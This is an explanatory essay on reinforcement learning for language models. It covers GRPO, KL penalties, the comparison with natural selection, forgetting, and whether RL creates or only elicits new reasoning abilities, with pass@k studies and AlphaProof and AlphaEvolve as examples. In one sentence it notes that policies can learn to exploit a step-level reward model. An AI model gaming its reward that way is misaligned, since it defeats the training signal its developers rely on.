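
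| Correct solutions out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts in a group fail, the model learns nothing about the problem from them. Every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero, even if one attempt was a single mistake away from a proof. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) RL can only retain a success that has already occurred, which is why the chance of sampling a rare solution matters so much.

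GRPO also reinforces unhelpful steps. In its basic form, it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so if a correct solution includes half a page of failed reasoning, that reasoning is reinforced too. This partly averages out over many rollouts, because similar detours also appear in wrong solutions, where GRPO makes them less likely. DeepSeek also tried scoring each step separately, which worked better in its tests than scoring only the final result. However, this requires a reward model for steps, which policies can learn to exploit.

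DeepSeek trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 144,000 questions, using 64 attempts per question. Its score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The rewards came from a reward model trained on whether answers were correct. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 later used GRPO with direct right-or-wrong rewards.

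### What the KL penalty allows

In recipes with a KL penalty, the reference model is usually the model as it was before RL. If $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

At the maximum, shifting a tiny amount of probability from one response to another can't bring any gain. This requires $r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ to be the same for every response. Solving for $\pi$ gives

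$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model finds a correct proof 1% of the time, the reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for anything else, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The proof's weight becomes $0.01 \times e^5 \approx 1.48$, compared with 0.99 for everything else, so its new probability is $1.48/2.47$, or about 60%. It would be only 2.7% with a strong penalty ($\beta = 1$) and 99.6% with a weak one ($\beta = 0.1$).

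A response with a probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward. A language model's output layer never assigns exactly zero, but the sampling procedure can. DeepSeek generated its attempts with nucleus sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step, so some responses could never appear. In the example above, a response with a probability of one in a billion would rise to only about 1.5 in 10 million, which is still far too rare to matter.

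Developers can raise this ceiling by updating the reference. DeepSeek's iterative version of GRPO periodically replaces it with the current policy. In the example, a second round would raise the proof's probability from 60% to 99.6%, and five rounds would raise that of the one-in-a-billion response to about 99%. But the formula assumes that training can compare all possible responses at once. Real training can only reward responses it has sampled, so it would almost certainly never start reinforcing the one-in-a-billion response.

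Mroueh extends the calculation to GRPO's normalised rewards. He proves that GRPO settles at a higher success rate than the reference model's, provided the reference model sometimes succeeds. His proof also assumes that the model can represent any policy, which is only approximately true of a real network.

### The comparison with natural selection

Sutton's three steps come from a tradition of comparing thought with evolution, and in this case the comparison extends to the equations. Biologists describe selection with the replicator equation:

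$$\dot{p}_i = p_i\,(f_i - \bar{f})$$

Here $p_i$ is type $i$'s share of the population, $f_i$ is its fitness, and $\bar{f}$ is the population's average fitness. A type's share grows if it is fitter than average and shrinks if it is less fit. In the standard version for separate generations, which *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) applies to RL, each type's new share is proportional to its old share times $e^{f_i}$. The KL-penalised optimum has the same form, with $r/\beta$ as the fitness. In both, a type that is absent at the start never appears.

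Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare GRPO with natural selection. They group a model's responses to one problem into a few approaches, give each approach its own logit, and calculate the average effect of training. The result resembles natural selection but favours common approaches more strongly. If a share $p$ of attempts succeeds, that share grows at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$ under the replicator equation, and to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$ under GRPO with a perfect checker. Under the replicator equation, the model's success rate therefore grows about 25 times more slowly on a problem it solves 1% of the time than on one it solves half the time. Under GRPO, it grows about 127 times more slowly.

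The same bias affects competition among correct approaches. Suppose one valid proof has a probability of 2% and another 1%. The replicator equation and the KL-penalised optimum would both keep the ratio at two to one, since the proofs are equally fit. Under ordinary gradient updates, an approach's logit rises in proportion to how often the policy samples it, so the more common proof's share grows. Rad and colleagues find that it eventually takes over completely, and call this diversity collapse. This is one way RL can lose entropy while its success rate goes up. The loss matters for discovery because the discarded proof might have generalised better to the next problem.

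Natural gradient ascent weakens the bias because it measures the size of each step by its effect on the probabilities instead of on the logits. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that this method recovers the replicator equation exactly. Rad and colleagues get the same result with a KL penalty that keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

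Chance also affects which approaches are kept. In a group of eight rollouts, one approach may appear three times and an equally good one only once, and the first then gains more probability. Rad and colleagues compare this with genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population. The typical size of these fluctuations is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so it is half as large with 32 rollouts as with eight.

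Their model also predicts that selection with an unreliable checker still eliminates wrong approaches eventually, but more slowly, provided the checker accepts correct attempts more often than wrong ones. A checker half as informative as a perfect one would need roughly twice as many updates. When Rad and colleagues added artificial noise to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, learning turned into unlearning near the predicted point, where correct and wrong attempts are equally likely to pass. If the prediction holds, more computation could make up for imperfect rewards, as long as the errors are random for each attempt. If the answer key for a problem is wrong, every correct attempt at that problem fails and some wrong attempts pass, so selection favors wrong attempts there however long training lasts. This may be why Zhu and Kang found lasting damage from wrong labels.

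The largest difference from evolution is that a language model produces all its responses with the same weights. In the replicator equation, a type that is absent from the population stays absent, however well other types do. In a network, rewarding one response also changes the probabilities of others, including responses that never appeared in training and responses to different problems. A model rewarded for checking its arithmetic on easy problems may start checking it on hard ones. When DeepSeek trained a model on questions from two English-language benchmarks, the model's score on a Chinese benchmark also rose, from 84.6% to 88.8%. So the replicator equation's rule about absent types applies only loosely to real models, and how much shared weights help with very rare solutions is an experimental question.

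The KL-penalised formula also doesn't describe the many RLVR recipes that leave out the penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to solve mathematics problems with tools, omits it, as did Shenfeld and colleagues. Without the penalty, every policy that always succeeds earns the same reward, and which one the model reaches depends on the path training takes.

### Training on one's own successes

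STaR, a method that Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, alternates between rejection sampling and SFT. A language model writes out its reasoning for a set of questions, trains only on the attempts that reach the right answer, and then attempts the questions again.

Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 3% of the time, by another 1% of the time, and fails otherwise, and a perfect checker filters its outputs. Of the examples that pass, 75% use the first method and 25% use the second. A model that fitted these examples perfectly would always succeed and would use the methods in the same proportions. The KL-penalised optimum approaches this same distribution as the penalty shrinks towards zero. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in general, filtering produces the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original.

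Chongli Qin and Jost Tobias Springenberg made the link to RL explicit in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning (and can be improved)* (2025). Suppose a model $q$ wrote the attempts and the reward $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The expected reward $J$ of a new policy $\pi_\theta$ then satisfies

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{q(y)}\,R(y)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[R(y)\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{q(y)}\right)\right]$$

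because $x \geq 1 + \log x$ for any positive $x$. The only part of the right-hand side that training can change is the average of $R(y)\log \pi_\theta(y)$, the log-probability of the successful attempts. Fine-tuning on those attempts therefore raises a lower bound on the RL objective.

The two sides are equal when $\pi_\theta$ matches $q$, the model that generated the attempts. The gap widens as the new policy moves away from $q$, so collecting fresh attempts during training should help. In DeepSeek's comparison on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on filtered attempts from the current policy did about as well at first as fine-tuning on attempts from the original model, and clearly better later. A single round of filtering gets only part of the benefit of a loop in which each success changes the next round of attempts.

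GRPO did better still in DeepSeek's experiment. DeepSeek attributes this to giving different responses different positive and negative weights. But GRPO also used a reward model, while the filter used a simple rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of learning from failures.

Filtered self-training has all three of Sutton's steps, even though it uses a supervised loss. STaR is a less clear case because, when the model answers a question wrong, the method gives it the correct answer and prompts it for reasoning that leads there. Some of the reasoning it keeps therefore justifies an answer that a person supplied and that the model might not have found alone.

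### Reinforcement learning on ordinary text

Two methods from 2025 blur the boundary from the other direction, by applying RL to the kind of text used in pretraining. In Reinforcement Pre-Training, from Microsoft researchers, the model writes some reasoning before it predicts the next token, and earns a reward if the prediction matches the text. RLP, from Nvidia researchers, scores the reasoning by how much it improves the prediction:

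$$r = \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \text{reasoning}) - \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

If a line of reasoning raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.05 to 0.20, the reward is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If it lowers the probability, the reward is negative. Neither method needs a person to write a question or an answer key, since any text supplies a target at every position.

In these methods, the model tries different lines of reasoning, each gets a score, and the scores change later attempts, so the reasoning goes through all three steps. A useful line of reasoning may well be one that no person wrote down. But the score measures agreement with a human text, so a model that reasoned its way to a better next sentence than the author's would lose reward. The methods can discover ways to predict human writing, which goes beyond imitation but falls short of what Sutton wants for science. They also show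 that Sutton's distinction cannot depend on whether the data is pretraining data.

A defender of ordinary pretraining could argue that it also keeps what worked, because human writing already records the results of trial and error. *DeepSeekMath* says the reward in SFT can be regarded as human selection, and a library of textbooks also reflects human selection, though more loosely.

Patel made a similar argument in the Dwarkesh interview, with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to processing the meat safely, and no individual could reason them all out. A culture develops them over generations, in a process Patel compared to RL, and young hunters learn them by imitating their elders. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

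The example supports both of them. Imitation can pass on the results of selection, which is why a base model is so useful, but the hunters who improved the method had to try something and see whether it got them food. Pretraining corresponds only to the imitation. The next-token loss trains the model towards false claims as readily as true ones, and widely copied text gets more weight whether or not it is right. Developers filter the text before training, but this is still people selecting among things people wrote. Pretraining never keeps something because the model tried it and it worked.

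### Keeping old skills while learning new ones

Retention can also mean keeping what a model had already learned. A model may lose this when it learns something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. RL seems to cause less of it than SFT does.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, some with SFT and others with GRPO, an RL method. They tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks, such as common-sense reasoning and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. As the RL models got better at the new task, their older skills stayed nearly unchanged. The SFT models reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more of their older skills. The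 loss was steepest when they trained on mathematics, where even small gains came with large drops on the unrelated benchmarks.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured only on the new task. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models, and 96% in a small network that had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. The network could answer with any digit of the right kind, so "2" and "4" were equally correct for an image of a 4. Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less accurately.

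This suggests why RL does better. There are usually many ways to succeed at a task, and the policy gradient reinforces ones the model already uses. SFT moves the model towards the way shown in the examples, which may be far from its own. Two further tests support this explanation. When the team chose SFT labels in the digit task to be as close as possible to what the model already tended to produce, SFT forgot even less than RL. On the chemistry questions, the source of the responses mattered more than learning from failures. Training on only the model's own correct answers gave results similar to GRPO's, while a method that used both good and bad answers from outside sources resembled SFT.

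Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, for an idealised version of the policy gradient, that training converges to the successful policy closest to the original. In the example with two methods, the shares would stay at 75% and 25%. Rad and colleagues' model instead predicts that the more common method takes over. The results differ because the proof treats each round as a complete re-fit to the successful responses, whereas Rad and colleagues follow small gradient steps. The measured entropy losses in RLVR fit Rad and colleagues' model better, so the proof probably overstates how well RL preserves less common methods. The experiments on forgetting don't depend on the proof.

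The language models in these tests were small, and each learned a single new task. The team says nobody yet knows why a larger KL divergence damages old skills. RL also doesn't prevent forgetting completely, so Zhipu ended GLM-5's training with distillation.

The finding is awkward for Sutton's argument. RL forgets less because it stays close to what the model could already do, but this might also keep it from discovering something very different.

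### What a released model can keep

A released model can still retain information outside its frozen weights. An agent fixing a program can keep a failed test result in its context, the text it is currently working from, and avoid repeating the mistake. Some assistants save notes about a user and load them into later conversations. Both methods can preserve a discovery, and a proof stored in a file is as valid as one stored in the weights.

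Sutton and Javed don't think stored memories and learning within a conversation are enough. When Sequoia Capital's interviewers raised them, Sutton answered that the weights never change. He said that creating a large language model involved forming a great many new concepts, and that a system should keep forming them instead of stopping after that. Javed explained that new context changes the model's state, and the model then responds in ways it had already learned. He accepts that some knowledge can be held in context, as long as the weights can change too.

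His example is people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their body is. At first they can't walk, because walking depended on that sense. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. A written reminder to watch their feet would be correct from the first day, but it would not give them the skill.

They call for continual learning, in which a model updates its weights from its own experience throughout its use. Javed gave two partial examples from the coding company Cursor: Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, and Composer, its coding model. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and then makes one update to the shared model. He counts this as continual learning but considers it inefficient, because someone who wants to teach the model something specific can't teach their own copy and has to compete with what 100,000 other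 people are teaching it.

A system that learns during use also needs a way to evaluate its output during use. Sutton told Dwarkesh that normal interaction must provide some way to tell what was right, and that a language model gets no such feedback on what it says. This is truer of conversation than of coding, where a programmer who accepts or deletes a suggested edit gives a usable, if noisy, signal about the model's output.

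Forgetting is the harder problem. Javed says that updating a whole model on one example damages what it already knows, and that Cursor avoids this by using large batches from many people. But a personal assistant has only a single stream of experience. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable" with the right algorithm. He would give each weight its own learned step size, tiny for most weights, so that a new example changes only the weights relevant to it. He would also have the network keep generating and testing new units, as continual backpropagation does.

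Sutton and Javed hope to combine the two parts over the next couple of years, so their solution is still a research plan. Shenfeld and colleagues also want models that learn for as long as people use them, but they make the more modest proposal of choosing training methods that stay close to the existing policy. They have shown this only for one new task at a time, not for the many tasks a model would meet over its lifetime. Developers normally finish both pretraining and post-training before people start using the model.

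## Whether post-training yields results that are both new and good

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning only raises the probability of solutions the base model could already write, or also produces solutions the base model would practically never reach. If it only raises the probability of solutions within the base model's reach, a trained model saves its users many attempts, but they could get the same solutions by sampling the base model enough times and using a good checker to pick out the correct ones.

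A language model gives almost every possible response some tiny probability, so the dispute depends on what it means to say the base model "could already write" something. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can reach in practice. Post-training elicits a capability if it only makes those behaviours more reliable, and creates one if it expands that set. Under these definitions, knowing that a developer used SFT or RL isn't enough to tell which happened.

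### Before and after training, with hundreds of attempts

The best-known evidence for elicitation comes from a study by Yue and colleagues, a runner-up for best paper at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference. They reasoned that if training had taught a model to solve new problems, it should solve more problems than the original model even when both get hundreds of attempts.

| Field | Models before RL | Tests |
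|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ |
| Questions about images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

In mathematics, RL started from base models, but in the other two fields it started from models that had already been through some fine-tuning. The comparisons in those two fields therefore show only what RL added to the fine-tuning.

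For each problem, the team drew $n$ attempts, counted the correct ones, $c$, and calculated the chance that $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ would include at least one correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If one attempt out of four is correct, for example, pass@1 is 25% and pass@2 is 50%. The team used 1,024 attempts per problem for the two smallest mathematics tests, AIME and AMC, and usually 128 for the larger ones.

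With one attempt per problem, the RL models outperformed the base models on every benchmark. As the number of attempts, $k$, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems at $k = 128$. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RL models known for strong AIME results, led by nearly 30 points at first but lost that lead as $k$ increased.

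An example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 20% of attempts and another on 5%. After RL, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 12.5% to 45%. With eight attempts per problem, however, the base model averages 58%, while the trained model cannot exceed 50%.

The same tradeoff appeared as a single training run progressed. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition problems excluded from training.

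| RL updates | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The RL model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

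They conclude that all the reasoning in the RL models' responses already exists in the base model, but their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. They argue partly from the RL model's responses having low perplexity (a measure of average surprise per token) under the base model, but they tested this on only two problems. Small differences per token also add up over a long response. If two responses of 1,000 tokens have perplexities of 1.20 and 1.21, the first is about 4,000 times as likely as the second.

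Their own results also contain exceptions. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RL algorithms, all six resulting models scored 0.2 to 1.2 points above the base model on MATH-500 at $k = 256$. One algorithm, Reinforce++, also scored 0.6 points higher on the 821 unseen problems. These leads are too small to show that RL expanded what the model can solve, but they contradict the project website's claim that base models overtake RL models "without exception".

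### Why training loses some solutions

Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, and it still scored below the base model at large $k$. Training with 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight helped slightly. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, although it might have been expected to preserve the base model's range.

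*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems the base model solves so rarely that few groups of rollouts include a correct attempt. The study also tested a remedy that sharpens the model only on problems with enough correct attempts and keeps it close to the base model on the risky ones. On 3,000 problems, this remedy preserved rare correct solutions that ordinary GRPO lost, so at least some of the narrowing comes from how developers apply RL.

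*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats RLVR as reweighting a set of strategies that many problems share, much like the KL-penalised optimum. Under this assumption, it proves that when different strategies suit different problems, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. But reweighting can't add a strategy to the set, so the proof assumes that RLVR can't produce new strategies, which is the point in dispute among researchers.

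### Lucky answers

A correct final answer doesn't always mean the model solved the problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. A base model that narrows the range a little before guessing would do better.

Yue and colleagues expected this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems, those with success rates under 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had answered 25 such problems and reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. On AIME 2024 it had answered seven, of which they set one aside as ambiguous and found sound reasoning for five of the other six. They also point out that a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and that their programming results followed the same pattern.

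Wen, Liu and colleagues checked the reasoning on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2026). Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both the right answer and correct reasoning. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they had a language model with 8 billion weights judge each one three times.

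They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RL on 17,000 mathematics problems. The base model caught up when only the answer had to be right, as in the earlier study. When the reasoning also had to be right, the RL model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The gap was wider on the 2025 contest, which took place too late to be in the base model's training data. The difference was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics questions.

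One of their examples shows that the plain measure can count a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. An AIME problem asks about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for right answers should improve the reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that faulty reasoning does. With a large group of attempts, GRPO's average advantages are

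$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \;\text{ for correct reasoning}, \qquad -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \;\text{ for faulty reasoning}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 20% of attempts reason correctly, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.1, correct reasoning gets an average advantage of +1.46 and faulty reasoning gets −0.36. Correct reasoning therefore becomes more common, as long as it leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does. The effect runs out once every attempt in a group gets the right answer. When the team repeated the DAPO training, the model eventually answered most training questions correctly almost every time, but the judge typically accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of those correct answers.

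These results are good evidence that RLVR improves reasoning as well as answers. They are weaker evidence that the RL model can solve problems that the base model can't, because the judge's mistakes affect the two models differently. If a base model solves a problem properly once in 1,024 attempts and the judge wrongly rejects that solution, the problem counts as unsolved. The same error rate would hardly affect an RL model with hundreds of correct solutions. Accepting a solution that passes any of the three checks reduces this risk, but doesn't help when the judge makes the same mistake every time.

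The programming results don't depend on a judge, and the two teams' findings differ. Wen and colleagues tested AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which Nvidia had trained by RL from a distilled model. With up to 1,024 attempts, it beat the distilled model on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench. A second RL model, Skywork-OR1-7B, also stayed ahead, and its lead at large $k$ came entirely from medium and hard problems. In mathematics, Skywork's RL model had no clear lead at large $k$, even when the reasoning had to be correct.

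### How rare is out of reach?

AceReason's developers reported that their model solved four AIME 2024 problems that the distilled model failed in 64 attempts. When Yue and colleagues sampled more from the distilled model, it solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120. Whether RL appeared to have created an ability or only elicited one therefore depended on how many samples the researchers drew.

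Some critics of pass@k say that even random typing would eventually produce a proof. Yue and colleagues reply that the size of the probability matters. If RL can draw millions of samples, it might find a solution that has a 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in each one, but it is extremely unlikely to find one with a chance of 1 in 10 billion. On most of the problems they studied, the base model succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts.

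That is a sensible way to measure what a model can reach, but it understates what RLVR contributes. Even if pretraining supplied the variation, RLVR still evaluates it and retains a rare success.

### Distillation

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike RL, expanded what a model could solve. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model stayed well above the original at every $k$, while a version trained by RL fell below the original at large $k$. They conclude that distillation adds reasoning patterns from the stronger teacher.

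DeepSeek had found a similar advantage for distillation on first attempts. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with large-scale RL scored 47.0%. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, reports both scores.

The comparison doesn't show that imitation is better than RL at discovery. R1 got its reasoning through RL on a far larger base model. The student was then trained to imitate R1's outputs, so it gained abilities that were new to it but that R1 already had.

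Wen and colleagues used teacher and student models of the same size. They fine-tuned the original Qwen2.5-32B on solutions that its own RL-trained version had written for the training problems. This ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reproduced nearly all of the RL model's performance on AIME. RL had produced solutions worth learning from, and fine-tuning on the base model's own correct solutions did not work as well. Even solutions containing errors became better training material as RL went on.

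### Longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* that earlier RL runs had covered too few subjects and stopped too early for models to explore. They trained a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and periodically reset the reference model for the KL penalty. On some logic puzzles, the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model nearly always succeeded. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some tasks that the original model already did well, pass@k at large $k$ fell after training, as in other studies.

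Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested 20 publicly released RL models, including a later version of ProRL, against the models they started from. They had between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, and all the starting models already wrote out long reasoning. Yang divided each gain in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing is the gain from reaching an answer before the token limit cuts the attempt off.
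- Reliability is the gain from being right more often once an attempt is finished.
- Reach is the gain on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the same figure with the two models swapped.

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing within the limit. When the starting model had enough room to finish, the main gain was in reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

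Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved. The starting model solved some of them when given 56 more attempts, and others reflected differences in how the answer was written. Only five reflected real differences in physics. In another check, a language model identified 26 steps that made an RL model's solution correct when its starting model's solution was wrong. All 26 also appeared in the starting model's other attempts. In 17 cases, the starting model had written the step in a wrong solution but failed to carry it through.

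This is the broadest test of released models, but it is a preprint by one independent researcher and has a limited range. Distillation had already widened what the starting models could do, which left RL less to add. Yang also tested only physics and mathematics, while ProRL's most striking results were on logic puzzles. Even so, the later ProRL model solved, on at least half its attempts, three problems that its starting model always got wrong, and there were no problems where the reverse was true. Three problems are not many, but they fit the claim that long training occasionally extends what a model can do.

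Other 2026 work suggests that the order of training problems and model size matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that standard RLVR mostly shifts probability among outputs the base model can already produce. It proposes a curriculum that gives the model enough structure to start solving problems that were previously too hard.

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RL directly to base models with 104 billion and one trillion weights, without SFT first. After the first stage of RL, the smaller model scored 65.3% on AIME 2026 and the larger one 84.2%. They describe an early "discovery" phase that widens the range of problems the model can solve, followed by a longer "sharpening" phase that makes it more reliable within that range. They say discovery "unlocks dormant pathways", which sounds closer to elicitation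 than to creation. But if their description of the phases is right, a comparison made late in training could miss an expansion that happened near the beginning.

### Tasks with many steps

Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might do more if a model could act, see what happened and try again. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) supports this. It compared models with 4 to 8 billion weights before and after RL on tasks that take several turns, including programming with feedback and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into a hole. The RL models kept their lead over the originals as the number of attempts grew. This held for three RL algorithms and several kinds of model.

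Greater reliability could account for much of this result. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the original model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the whole task on only 0.08% of attempts, so even with 256 attempts it has only an 18% chance of finishing at least once. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 95% without teaching the model any new steps, the model completes the task on 36% of attempts.

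This makes elicitation harder to distinguish from creation than it seems on short mathematics problems. A long proof can be new even if every step in it is familiar, and the person or program that completes it has discovered something.

### Combining known skills

If new results can come from steps a model already knows, RL needs to teach it how to combine them. Several controlled studies tested whether RL can do this, using artificial tasks that let researchers decide exactly what a model had been trained on.

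The clearest gains came from training on combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems into two-part problems for training and tested the models on three-part ones. The scores are average accuracy over eight attempts.

| Model size (weights) | RL on the original problems | RL on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3 | 69.4 |
| 8 billion | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| 14 billion | 70.1 | 80.4 |
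| 30 billion | 58.5 | 78.4 |

The models applied what they had learned to longer combinations than they had trained on. But average accuracy can't show whether the original models would have solved the same problems if given hundreds of attempts.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models to work with data structures, which programmers use to store and retrieve items. One group practised individual operations, and the other practised tasks that combined them. Training used five to ten items, and the tests used up to 30. Only the group that practised combined tasks learned how the operations affected one another.

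*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) taught a model a set of basic operations and then left eight of them, a third of the total, out of the RL stage. The model did badly on combinations that needed the missing operations. Practising combinations that contained these operations largely fixed the problem, but practising the operations alone did not.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found the condition that seems to connect these results. Small models that could reliably carry out every basic step still failed to learn to combine those steps through RL if they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of supervised practice with combinations, the models could produce complete solutions, and RL then improved them substantially.

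Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) varied pretraining and RL separately in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained on synthetic problems with two to ten operations. RL on problems the model already handled well improved its first attempts but not pass@128. RL raised pass@128 when the training problems were slightly beyond the pretraining range, where the model failed often but not always. RL on problems that were far too hard did little.

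### Where the evidence points

For mathematics problems with a single answer, and for models with about 1.5 to 32 billion weights, most of the gain from standard RLVR is elicitation. The strongest evidence is the repeated crossing of the pass@k curves and Yang's finding that the starting models' other attempts already contained the decisive steps. Lucky answers explain some of the crossing but not all of it, since Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programs that had to pass tests.

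However, this finding reflects particular training methods, not a limit on RL. The evidence for expansion is stronger when training problems are just beyond what the model can do, when tasks have many steps, or when training runs for a long time over varied subjects. These results come mainly from small models and artificial tasks, and there is little evidence from larger models. In a preliminary test, Yue and colleagues found no expansion in Magistral-medium, which they describe as close to the leading models and trained purely with RLVR, while Tang and colleagues report an early expansion in a model with a trillion weights. Yue and colleagues do not rule out that larger models and more data would change the outcome.

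All these studies use problems with known answers, so even the clearest expansion of what a model can solve wouldn't show whether post-training leads to anything new to mathematics or science.

### AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

AlphaProof comes closer to producing results that are both new and good. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. People first translated the problems into the formal language Lean, and the system then worked for up to three days, while contestants have nine hours in total. The problems had known solutions, but AlphaProof had to find its own proofs, and a proof checker verified them, so guessing the right answer was not enough.

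AlphaProof kept training during the contest, so its success can't be credited to a fixed model with search. For a hard problem, it generated many variations, tried to prove them, and updated its weights on the proofs that worked. The variations served as the kind of stepping stones that the composition studies found useful. DeepMind's 2025 paper on the system reports that both the long RL run beforehand and the training on variations raised the share of problems it could prove. RL therefore accounts for a good part of the result, although the system began by learning from human proofs and people chose and translated the problems.

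AlphaEvolve has produced new mathematical results. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual method, which applies Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice, needs 49. Google DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about three-quarters and improved on it on about a fifth.

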